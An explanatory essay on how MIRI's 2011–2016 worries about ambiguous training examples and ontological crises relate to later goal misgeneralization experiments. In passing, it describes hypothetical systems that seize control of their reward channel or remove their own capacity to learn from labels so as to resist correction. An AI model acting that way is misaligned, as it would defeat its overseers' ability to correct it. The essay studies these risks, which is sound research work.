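# From Ontology and Distributional-Shift Worries to Goal Misgeneralization

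## What does it mean for a machine to learn a goal?

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In the best-known case, a video-game agent that had been rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of each level kept running to the end after experimenters moved the coin. The name dates from 2022, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, raised related worries around 2015. They argued that a system taught its goal from examples could learn the wrong one if the examples fit several goals, and that the goal could lose its clear meaning if the system's model of the world later changed.

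Both the worry and the experiments assume that a machine can learn a goal. The people who raised the worry meant something rather different by that than the people who ran the experiments, so it is easy to misjudge how the two bear on each other.

### Labels and rewards

Nobody knows how to write down a rule that picks out cats in a video. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses this example to introduce supervised learning, in which programmers train a recognizer on labelled examples instead of writing the rule themselves. They collect images, label each one "cat" or "no cat", and run a learning algorithm that compares the recognizer's answers with these labels. The algorithm then adjusts the recognizer's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the recognizer does well on the collected images and, with luck, on others like them.

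Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, suits systems that have to act. The system (usually called an agent) takes an action, the situation changes, and a reward function written by the designers returns a number. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make behaviour that led to high reward more likely. The reward only grades what the agent did, without giving the right answer as a label would, so the agent has to find good behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it.

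Either way, the designers choose a measure of success and the algorithm finds the rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this in general terms. Training looks for a function *f* that turns inputs *x* into outputs *y*. For the cat recognizer, *x* is an image and *y* is a label; for an agent, *x* is the current state or the history of its observations, and *y* is an action. The algorithm searches a family of functions *f*(θ), one for each setting θ of the parameters, and selects among them by their score on the training data. A problem can arise when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but give different outputs on later data. Because the training score cannot separate them, which one emerges depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some functions over others, and on chance, such as the parameters'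 random starting values.

### A dog and a newspaper

A household example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose an owner wants a dog to bring in the newspaper every morning and gives the dog a biscuit whenever the paper reaches the kitchen.

Having the paper in the kitchen is the *intended goal*, the outcome the designers want the system to bring about. The biscuit and the owner's rule for giving it are the *specification*, which covers any reward, label or other feedback designers use to tell a system what they want. After some weeks, the dog has a habit of going to the front step when it hears the gate, picking up whatever is there and carrying it to the kitchen. That habit is its *policy*, the trained rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does.

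A policy doesn't require foresight. But if the dog scratches at the door because it expects someone to open it, the dog is using a small *world-model*, an internal description of its surroundings for predicting the results of its actions.

Every morning during training, the newspaper was the only thing on the step. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training cases come from, including how often each kind occurs, and for this dog it contains no morning with a parcel. Then one day the newspaper lands in the hedge and a courier leaves a parcel on the step. This is a *distributional shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose strategies, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor.

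The dog brings in the parcel, as though its goal had always been to carry in whatever is on the step. That is a *proxy goal*, one that fits the training cases as well as the intended goal does but differs from it elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that a proxy goal encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal in the training environment but not in new ones. There is therefore a risk that policies will, in the paper's deliberate wording, "behave as if in pursuit of the proxy goal" once in use.

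The owner rewarded the dog correctly, giving it a biscuit only for the newspaper. If the owner had given it one for any object at all, the fault would have been in the specification, which is usually called *misspecification*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes that fault from the dog's but allows that a single system can have both. The dog also remained competent. If the sight of a parcel had sent it round in circles, that would have been a *capability generalization failure*, in which a trained system stops acting competently in a new situation.

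### A rating part that designers build

Soares imagines a powerful system that uses a large amount of data to build a causal model of its universe. The system uses this model to predict the likely outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes by some method, and takes the action that leads to the best one. For this system, learning a goal means changing its ratings in response to labelled data, which it extracts from certain observations. Such a value learner classifies outcomes in the way that an image recognizer classifies images.

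Let *M*(*a*) be the outcome that the world-model predicts for action *a*, and let *R* be the rating given to an outcome. The system picks the action with the highest *R*(*M*(*a*)). The labels train *R*, while *M* comes from everything the system observes. Soares calls this description a simplification, and it was a thought experiment about machines far beyond those of 2015, but it places the goal in *R*, because the designers put it there.

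Four years earlier, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described a similar agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. These states are defined in the agent's own world-model, so they depend on its *ontology*, the basic kinds of thing the model is built from. A goal stated in terms of atoms may therefore have nothing to apply to in a later model without atoms.

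These researchers considered training such a system by reward and rejected the idea. De Blanc objected that the builders of an agent care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those. (Here "proxy" refers to the signal itself, whereas a proxy goal is something the system learns.) Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, expected that agents extremely good at maximizing a reward defined over their observations would find clever ways to seize control of those observations. Soares repeated the point in a footnote, saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could gain decisive control over its reward channel. The reasoning seems to assume that an agent trained by reward ends up with reward as its goal.

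### A goal implicit in a trained network

The experiments of 2021 used simpler systems and did not need that assumption. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reward to train neural networks to play simple games. Each network takes the screen as input and outputs a move. The researchers did not build in a world-model or a component for rating outcomes, although something like either might have formed in the network's parameters. The training method also uses a second network, the "critic", which estimates how valuable a situation is, but the critic serves to train the first network, the "policy", which chooses the moves.

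In this setting, reward shapes the policy only during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) state in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training ends, a learned system's behavior no longer depends on the objective its designers used to select it. The agents that misgeneralize in the games provide modest support for this, since they score poorly on the reward that trained them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are pursuing reward.

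In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) say that a system "has beliefs" about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and "has goals" if it is optimizing some objective function. Having goals in this sense could mean that the system contains an objective and searches for ways to satisfy it, or only that it behaves in a way that happens to score well on one.

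Hubinger and colleagues used a bottle cap to distinguish the two readings. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the optimizing for that result was done by its human designer, not by the cap. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. They call whatever a system appears from the outside to be optimizing its "behavioral objective". Arguably everything has one, though it can be too trivial to be useful, as with a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

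The later experiments rely on the outside view. For Shah and colleagues, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if we can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well there. They say that this requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it, and that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues likewise state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimization in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. This makes "goal" a loose word for a pattern of behaviour, but it still helps us make predictions. Saying that the dog is after whatever is on the step, rather than the newspaper in particular, lets us predict what it will do with tomorrow's parcel.

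### Why the difference matters

In Soares's imagined machine, skill and goal are separate by construction. Designers build the rating part, *R*, so *M* can be excellent while *R* is wrong, and nobody needs an experiment to see that the result would be a capable system doing the wrong thing. In a single trained network, the goal is implicit and the same process produces both skill and goal, so it is much less obvious that one could fail while the other survived. The network might lose its skill in an unfamiliar situation, and according to Langosco and colleagues, earlier research had typically concentrated on failures of that kind. Somebody had to test whether a network could remain skilful and still pursue the wrong goal.

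*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) connects the two pictures. It considers a policy that plans with two separate components: a transition model that predicts the effects of actions, and a reward model that it uses to choose among plans. This is close to Soares's design. Improving the transition model would probably make the policy less likely to act incompetently in new situations. But if the reward model were systematically biased, the same improvement could do harm, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The paper uses such policies to build intuition, then extends the question to "model-free" policies, which choose actions without planning through such a model.

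When something goes wrong in a system with a separate rating part, designers can at least ask which cases the labels did not settle, or whether the rating part's terms still refer to anything after the world-model has changed. A trained network has no separate component for the goal, so designers have to look for it among the parameters or infer it from behaviour in the situations they thought to test. Those situations may not distinguish one possible goal from another, just as a dog that has only ever found newspapers on the step gives no sign of which goal it has. The ontology worry makes immediate sense when the goal and the world-model are separate parts that can stop matching. It is harder to say whether a single network can have an equivalent problem.

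The main steps ran as follows. Some of these works cite their predecessors, and others only resemble them.

- 2011: de Blanc, at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), describes agents whose goals lose their meaning when their world-models change.
- 2014 and 2015: MIRI sets out its research agenda in six reports, of which Soares's on value learning is the last, as MIRI's *New report* notes.
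- 2016: Taylor and colleagues at MIRI, and Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain and elsewhere, publish agendas aimed at modern machine learning.
- 2019: Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens when a trained network is itself an optimizer with its own objective.
- 2021: Langosco and colleagues release the first version of their game experiments, under the name "objective robustness".
- 2022: They adopt "goal misgeneralization", a term proposed by Rohin Shah, and Shah and colleagues add a wider set of examples that includes language models.

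Which parts of the worry of 2015 did the experiments of 2021 and 2022 keep, which did they change, and which did they drop?

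## What was the 2015 worry about goals learned from examples?

A set of examples can all be labelled correctly and still not determine which property the labels refer to. This was well known about image classifiers long before MIRI released Soares's report on value learning in January 2015. In a short section headed "Unforeseen Inductions", Soares applied this point to machines that act on what they have learned. He offered a thought experiment about happy people, a story about tanks, and a problem he did not know how to solve, but no theorem or experiment.

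### From happy people to animatronics

The thought experiment grew out of a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested training a simple system to recognize positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system that would take whatever actions it predicted would lead to many such emotions. Soares objects that nothing in this design would lead the intelligent system to favor real emotions over imitations. It could get the most positive readings by producing vast numbers of animatronics, mechanical figures that mimic happiness just well enough to trigger the recognizer. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

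To show why the system would stray so far from ordinary life, Soares describes outcomes by the number of human-shaped objects that appear to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience falls in a small region where the objects are about two metres in size and have moral worth. Hibbard's goal depends only on the number. Smaller objects allow a higher number, because the mass of one 70-kilogram person would make a thousand 70-gram dolls, but the smallest objects that can mimic the outward signs of emotion have little moral worth. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

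Hibbard's goal was wrong as stated. Soares argues that teaching the system from examples of good and bad outcomes instead could also lead to the animatronics.

Suppose the programmers collect real cases of happy human beings, which they rate highly, and real cases of pointless human suffering, which they rate poorly. The learner needs a general rule to rate new outcomes. Both "happy human beings are valuable" and "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable" fit the data, because every human-shaped thing that proclaimed happiness in the collection was a happy human being. Soares thinks the second rule may well be the simplest one that fits. A learner that adopted it would give high ratings to outcomes full of smiling machines, and a system built to bring about the highest-rated outcome would start making those machines.

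The appeal to simplicity is the weakest step in the argument. Soares doesn't say how to measure simplicity, and which rule is simpler depends on the concepts a learner already has. If its world-model contains a compact concept of a person, "happy person" could be easier to express than a list of outward signs. But the worry still holds if the wrong rule isn't the simplest, as long as the data don't rule it out and the designers have no other assurance that the learner will avoid it.

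One extra example, an animatronic with a low rating, would have distinguished these two rules. Soares finds it entirely plausible that designers would leave it out because it would seem "too obvious" to include. He wonders how many similar omissions we fail to notice because we think in human-centred ways.

Adding the missing case afterwards helps only with that case. Soares makes a similar point about hand-written goals. If designers forbid animatronics, the system may drug people instead, and if they forbid drugs, it may directly stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Designers who patch a training set have a similar problem, because they can only add the counterexamples they have thought of.

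### Correct labels, poor coverage

Both routes lead to animatronics, but for different reasons. Hibbard's proposal told the system to pursue the wrong thing. The training set, by contrast, is labeled correctly, with high ratings for happy people and low ratings for suffering people, but it contains no example of something that looks happy without being a happy human. Adding a million more examples of happy humans wouldn't help.

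Ordinary testing may not reveal the gap either. Soares warns that any dimension of value missing from the training set is probably missing from the test environment too. The same people usually design both, with the same assumptions.

Soares describes how the designers could fail to correct the system once it started building dolls. Suppose the system already rates outcomes full of animatronics highly, and its world-model predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and so lead to fewer animatronics. If it can remove the mechanism by which it learns from labels, it may rate that action highly. It would not automatically value its own capacity for correction. This part of the argument assumes a machine that can model and modify itself, which is a much stronger assumption than the one about gaps in the data.

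An image classifier with a similar gap makes mistakes when someone happens to show it an unusual picture. A system that searches for the highest-rated outcome is at greater risk, because the search can lead it to the very outcomes that its training never covered and its rule overrates. This is why Soares could see a new kind of danger in an old pattern-recognition problem.

### The tank story

Soares retells what he calls a classic parable of machine learning to show that learners make this sort of mistake. Researchers wanted an algorithm to tell whether a picture of woods contained a concealed tank. They photographed empty woods one day and woods with tanks the next. The trained classifier did extremely well, even on pictures withheld from training, but poorly on new photographs. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier had learned to recognize brightness.

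The tank story fits the argument closely. Every picture with a tank carried the right label, and the withheld pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures, so they had the same gap. The story is doubtful as history, though. Soares cites Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), who call it a "legend" in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* and reverse the weather, putting the tanks on the sunny day. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI put the tanks on cloudy days in 2008, warning that the story might not be fact, and on sunny days in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital.

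The writer Gwern tried to find the original source of the tank story and concluded, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, that the events probably never happened. Gwern collected versions dating back to the early 1990s and found that they differ in almost every detail. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The pictures with and without tanks may differ because of clouds, the angle of the shadows or an accident in developing the film. The versions that include a citation cite another retelling.

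The tank story may have a little truth behind it. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network trained to detect tanks. At the talk, he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no sign that anyone ever confirmed this, but guesses that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recognizer for aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Their method seems to have removed overall brightness from the images, in which case it could hardly have made the mistake in the story. The US Army then classified the final reports, which may have left the rumour unanswered.

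Gwern advises people to use real cases instead. In one, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and his colleagues built a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most affect the answer, revealed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Here too the labels were right, but nobody had thought to vary the bubbles.

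Such failures needn't be total. Gwern cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a car recognizer trained on one standard image collection fell from 57% to 36% accuracy when tested on another. The recognizer had still evidently learned something about cars. Gwern also argues that the problem tends to limit itself when a system keeps learning in use, because each error supplies a new example that can correct it. That seems reasonable for an insect classifier, but it is less reassuring for the machine Soares had in mind, which might have an incentive to block the correction. The real cases support the claim that correct labels can teach the wrong concept, but they do not show that a system would competently pursue such a concept as a goal, and Soares had no example of that in 2015.

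### Several names for the problem

Soares concluded that a safe value learner would itself have to notice dimensions that might matter but on which its training data give no information, and then ask its operators about them. He called this task *ambiguity identification*. In MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein list a technical problem of the same name, which is to identify the dimensions that the training data do not cover well, given a training set and a world-model. They add that the problem also arises outside value learning but is especially important there.

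Yudkowsky's page on Arbital describes the problem in terms of concepts instead of dimensions. An *inductive ambiguity* exists when more than one fairly simple concept fits the data, even if one of them is much simpler than the others. Someone looking at the tank pictures might see that the labels could mean tanks, sunny days or bright images, and ask which was intended. Yudkowsky wanted an algorithm that would also notice the ambiguity and ask, rather than give most of the probability to the simplest concept.

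He also distinguished this from a more familiar procedure in which a learner asks about borderline cases to find where a boundary lies. Suppose a learner has already decided that brightness distinguishes the tank pictures. It might show the user random pixel patterns of intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the learner is doing, answers "not a tank" each time, and the learner concludes that only quite bright images count. The user has answered many questions truthfully, but the learner has only refined the wrong concept.

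By 2016 the name had changed again. Taylor and colleagues call the problem "inductive ambiguity identification" and ask how to train systems to detect and report cases where the training data leave the classification highly under-determined. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk from the same year, uses both that name and "ambiguous test examples". Depending on the version of the problem, a system has to notice a neglected dimension, a rival concept, or a particular case that it cannot classify with confidence. A system can detect an odd case when it arrives, but a planner that is about to fill the world with dolls should ideally notice the neglected dimension before it acts.

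### 1,024 goals that fit the same data

An invented example shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. Suppose every highly rated case in a training set contains a smiling figure, and no poorly rated case does. Suppose also that *k* other yes-or-no features are present in every case, whatever its rating. For instance, the figure has a brain, it stands less than 3,000 metres above sea level, and the wind is below 50 kilometres an hour.

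Each subset of those *k* features gives a possible goal, "bring about figures that smile and have every feature in the subset". All the highly rated cases satisfy this goal because they have all the features, and none of the poorly rated ones do because nobody in them smiles. Each feature can be in or out of the subset, so there are 2ᵏ goals of this simple form alone, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. When *k* is 10, that makes 1,024 goals.

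Suppose the designers intended "smiles and has a brain". The goal with the fewest conditions is "smiles", which animatronics also satisfy. Even if the learner were restricted to goals with exactly one further condition, it would have ten candidates. "Smiles and stands below 3,000 metres" would be exactly as simple as "smiles and has a brain" and would fit the examples equally well.

To resolve this ambiguity, Soares and Fallenstein suggested research into generating queries that resemble earlier training data but differ along the ambiguous dimension. The system could describe an ordinary scene with a smiling figure that has every usual feature except a brain. If the operators rate the scene poorly, they eliminate the 512 goals that don't require a brain. The system could then describe a smiling person on a high mountain. A high rating eliminates every remaining goal that requires low ground,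 which leaves 256. Each answer halves the number, so ten well-chosen questions reduce 1,024 goals to one.

The number of goals grows exponentially with *k*, but the number of questions grows only linearly. The main obstacle is that a real training set has far more than ten features that never vary, and nothing in the data indicates which to ask about first. Each of these features was present in every case, so swapping the names "has a brain" and "stands below 3,000 metres" would not change the data.

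With 1,000 such features and 20 questions a day, a system that asked in random order would take about 25 days on average to reach the question about brains, and could take 50. Soares imagines a similar case, without the numbers, in which a system spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and only asks about brains long after the programmers have lost interest. It may not be obvious to the system that people care more about whether a human-shaped thing has a brain than about whether it is on a mountain.

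### How do people know which differences matter?

People deal with this kind of ambiguity all the time. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 will probably continue with 16, though 14 would also fit a rule, in which each gap is two larger than the one before. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that "continue the sequence" questions in intelligence tests have more than one possible answer, but most people share a sense of which one is reasonable. When a neural network gives an unexpected answer, they say, we could call it a failure to generalize, or equally say that the network had been using a different definition of the category all along.

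Soares suggested studying how humans learn concepts from so few examples, and pointed to work by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. In one of their cases, a child hears the word "horse" applied to three different kinds of horse. The word could mean all horses, all animals, or all horses except Clydesdales. If it meant all animals, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were horses. "All horses except Clydesdales" avoids the coincidence but is an odd meaning for a common word, which leaves "all horses" as the only one of the three that avoids both problems.

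Applied to the smiling figures, the reasoning from coincidence would favour a very narrow goal. If only smiling mattered, it would be surprising for every example to include a brain, low ground and light wind. But this reasoning supports requiring low ground as strongly as requiring a brain, so on its own it would lead the system to reject happy people on mountains. To single out the brain, the system would need background knowledge of what people tend to care about, which the labelled examples do not supply.

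Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at MIRI, saw this as fundamentally a question about how humans form concepts. According to the abstract of his 2015 paper *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*, there is evidence that human brains form concepts using a fairly small number of rules and mechanisms. If so, it might be possible to build AI systems that use similar criteria and so form similar concepts. Such a system would be more likely to treat a doll and a person as different kinds of thing before anyone told it that the difference mattered.

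How much hope this offers depends on how much of human life shapes human concepts. Sotala's view is that engineers might copy a fairly small set of mechanisms, though *My new paper*, a post presenting a draft, mentions possible complications from the embodied nature of human thought, vestiges of evolution and the social nature of concepts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus were much more pessimistic in 1992. They held that a network would share our sense of appropriate generalization only if it shared the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and even socialization.

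Soares also considered a system that would learn what to ask by modelling its operators. A sufficiently refined model of humans might already contain enough information for the system to infer that people care more about brains than breezes. In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano likewise thought that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict how a human would classify an unfamiliar image, so he saw the problem as one of motivation rather than inductive ability. Soares thought the hard part would be designing the system to use its knowledge of people in exactly the right way.

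## What happens to a goal when the system's model of the world changes?

When we worry about ambiguous examples, we assume that the system's world-model contains brains, mountains and smiles, and ask which of them the goal depends on. But a system that keeps learning may rebuild its model out of different parts. Something must then determine which parts of the new model, if any, the old goal was about. MIRI called this problem *ontology identification*. In its research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein split it into two questions: how to find the ontology of the goals inside a given world-model, and which kinds of world-model allow this at all. De Blanc called the change of model that makes this problem urgent an *ontological crisis*.

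### A machine for making diamond

The standard example is a goal about the amount of diamond in the world. This amount is defined unusually precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

Soares imagines programmers who think in terms of atoms and want a system to produce diamond. They label each training outcome with its count of suitably bound carbon atoms. The learner can only use these labels if it can find the atoms in an outcome, so the programmers examine the structure of the system's world-model and write a tool that identifies them. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Ontology identification problem* suggests one possible tool. If the model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it, the tool counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

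Later the system learns nuclear physics. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, with no separate entry for atoms. The tool searches this model for 6s and finds none, so it rates every outcome zero, including a planet made of diamond.

One might expect the system to stop, since it no longer prefers anything to anything else. Soares points out that it would not. A careful reasoner keeps a little probability on hypotheses it has nearly abandoned, and in some of those the universe still has fundamental carbon atoms hiding somewhere. Suppose the system gives these hypotheses one chance in a million, and let *D*(*a*) be the amount of diamond they predict for action *a*. The expected rating of the action is then

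0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × *D*(*a*).

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects which action the system chooses. Reducing the chance to one in a billion would make all the ratings a thousand times smaller but leave their order unchanged. The system would still plan with its full ability for a universe it considers almost certainly unreal.

### An agent that can only consider atoms

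Yudkowsky extends the example by removing nuclear physics from the hypotheses. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Nobody could make AIXI pursue diamond directly, because a program that predicts a webcam's output can represent the world in any way, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds in that representation.

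Yudkowsky restricts the agent to programs that simulate universes of classical atoms, and calls the result AIXI-atomic. This lets the agent find diamonds, since every hypothesis now represents atoms in a known format. He also assumes a known way to translate each simulated universe into predictions for the agent's webcam. Then he asks what would happen if the agent ran in our universe and saw the results of quantum experiments.

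The agent can't conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical. The simplest hypothesis still available to it is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe *outside* that computer. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what behaviour this would lead to, but we have no reason to expect the agent to fill our own universe with diamond.

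Yudkowsky's explanation covers both machines, even though one has a nuclear model and the other can't form one. Giving a universe zero probability has the same effect on an agent's choices as giving every outcome in it the same utility, because in either case nothing that happens there can favour one action over another.

One objection is that programmers today know about protons and quantum fields, so they would not make this particular mistake. Yudkowsky replies that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something beneath them. I think many readers will find his other reply stronger, which concerns more ordinary changes. A practical system would model an aeroplane's wings for aerodynamics and its atoms for chemistry, rather than modelling everything atom by atom. It might reorganize these levels whenever it found a more efficient representation.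 Yudkowsky expects such changes to cause trouble long before any new physics does.

### Why not state the goal in observations?

The observations in an agent's model keep the same form through every change of theory. A camera, for example, delivers the same kinds of image whether the system explains them by atoms or by quantum fields. As de Blanc notes, a goal defined entirely over sequences of observations would never go through an ontological crisis, and AIXI avoids one in this way.

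The drawback is that a very capable agent could take control of what it observes, the same problem that led MIRI's researchers to reject training by reward. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) adds that better sensors would only be harder to deceive, because the agent achieves the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward.

Soares concludes that judging how well an agent has done requires looking at what happened in its environment. In his formal setting, the environment is a Turing machine (an idealized computer program) together with a record of the agent's observations and actions. To count diamonds, we would need to find the atoms in that program.

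He thinks it plausible that any detailed and accurate model of our world has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, much as an atomic model has something that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be "convoluted and full of edge cases". A quantum model doesn't include a list of atoms, and the programmers' concept of an atom was never exactly right, so the goal has to keep working even though it refers to things that, strictly speaking, don't exist.

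### De Blanc's translation between models

Four years before Soares's reports, de Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal from one model to another. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state.

Two kinds of table describe such a model completely. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Let *T*₀ˣ and *A*₀ belong to the old model and *T*₁ˣ and *A*₁ to the new one. Both models have the same actions and observations.

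The programmers have assigned a utility *U* to every state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map *φ* from new states to old ones, then gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. The map can be uncertain. If it sends a new state *s* to old state *o* with probability *φ*(*o* | *s*), the new utility is the average

*U*′(*s*) = Σₒ *φ*(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*).

The method's main attraction is that the programmers only have to understand the old model, where they wrote down the goal, and not the new one. De Blanc even suggests translating the utilities into every model the agent might later adopt, before anyone switches it on.

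The result then depends on the choice of *φ*. De Blanc asks that this choice depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. If the models have exactly the same structure, *φ* should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact. His reason is that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other.

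To measure the resemblance he adds a second map in the other direction, written *φ*⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. He then asks how well each model can stand in for the other:

- To predict an action in the new model, translate the current state into the old model with *φ*, take the action there, and translate the result back with *φ*⁻¹. The answer should be close to *T*₁ˣ.
- The same detour in the opposite direction should give something close to *T*₀ˣ.
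- Translating a new state into the old model and reading off the observation should give something close to *A*₁.
- Translating an old state into the new model should likewise give something close to *A*₀.

De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the true distribution and *q* the approximation. It is zero when the two agree and infinite when *q* assigns zero probability to something that can happen. De Blanc adds up these divergences over all states and actions and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

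### A corridor that turns out to be longer

His test case is a corridor. The agent at first models it as four cells in a row, and it can step left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The observations determine most of *φ*. If *φ* mapped the new right end to an inner cell, the old model would predict the wrong observation there, and the divergence would be infinite. So *φ* maps ends to ends and inner cells to inner cells. The movements then match the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third.

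That leaves the middle cell, which has no counterpart. Suppose *φ* sent it to the old second cell. A step left from there reaches the left end, whereas a step left from the real middle cell reaches another inner cell. Sending it to the old third cell creates the same mismatch for steps to the right. De Blanc's program searched from random starting points by making small improvements. In the best of its ten runs, it sent the middle cell to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496.

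This hardly matters for the agent's goal. The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

However, the map is rougher than that result suggests. In the new model, a step right from the middle cell always leads to the fourth cell. Multiplying de Blanc's tables together shows that the detour through the old model gives this outcome a probability of only about 36%. It gives nearly 50% to the right end, which can't be reached from the middle in one step. The rule uses the best available translation to assign utilities, even when that translation is poor.

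### Where the answer is arbitrary

Suppose the goal had been to stand in the *third* of the four cells. De Blanc's map gives the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about one half. The agent would head for the fourth cell, or for the middle cell if something blocked the way.

The half is hard to interpret. In the old corridor, the third cell was both "one step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end". With five cells, the first description fits the fourth cell and the second fits the middle one. The method doesn't determine which description the programmers meant, because it derives a compromise from how the cells connect, and those connections contain no information about what anyone wanted.

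De Blanc saw a version of this in his own example. He allowed that, "stretching plausibility a bit", an agent whose goal was the right end of the corridor might stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected. His rule excludes that reading, but it relies on what the agent can see at the ends.

A smaller invented example lacks even that help. A coin lies in a sealed box. The agent can flip it or wait, its sensor always shows a closed box, and its goal is for the coin to be heads up. The agent then adopts a new model with two states, *p* and *q*, in which flipping switches between the states and waiting changes nothing. Mapping *p* to heads and *q* to tails gives a total divergence of zero, and so does the reverse. The two maps imply opposite goals, and the random starting point of the search determines which one the agent gets. Using the names of the states would break the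 tie, but de Blanc's first requirement forbids that.

Exact symmetries like this one are probably rare in a detailed model of the real world, but near-ties may not be rare, and de Blanc's search stopped at several different maps even for the corridor. The method also discards information that a real learner would often have. Someone who discovers the nucleus usually discovers it as a part of the atom, so the new theory comes with an account of how it relates to the old one.

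De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and hoped it would start a discussion. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors change or the new model divides time differently. In 2015, Soares still called De Blanc's work a preliminary examination of an open problem.

### The same world under a different description

A system's camera is pointed at a diamond ring. On Monday the system explains the image in terms of atoms, and its hard-coded tool for counting diamond finds some. On Tuesday the system explains the same image in terms of nuclei and electrons, and the tool finds none, even though only the system's description of the ring has changed.

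This differs from the case of the dog and the parcel, in which the world itself changed, and from the photographs of tanks, which were ambiguous before anything changed. The remedies differ too. A learner would find out from one animatronic with a low rating that smiling isn't enough, but a thousand more diamond rings with high ratings wouldn't help a tool that looks for type-6 objects in a model without any.

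A system's model of the world can change without new evidence, since the system might find a better way to organize what it already knows just by thinking for longer. In practice the two kinds of change will often happen together, because surprising observations are a common reason to replace a model, but either can happen alone.

People go through something similar. The entry *ontological crisis* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. The world hasn't changed, but goals that came from the old view may no longer make sense, and the person has to rebuild them. Yudkowsky similarly interprets the despair some people feel on hearing that everything is "only atoms". Human desires attach to the brain's built-in representation of other people, and don't automatically attach to a mental picture of a cloud of atoms.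 Most people seem to get through this and still care about their friends, and De Blanc proposed studying how they do it.

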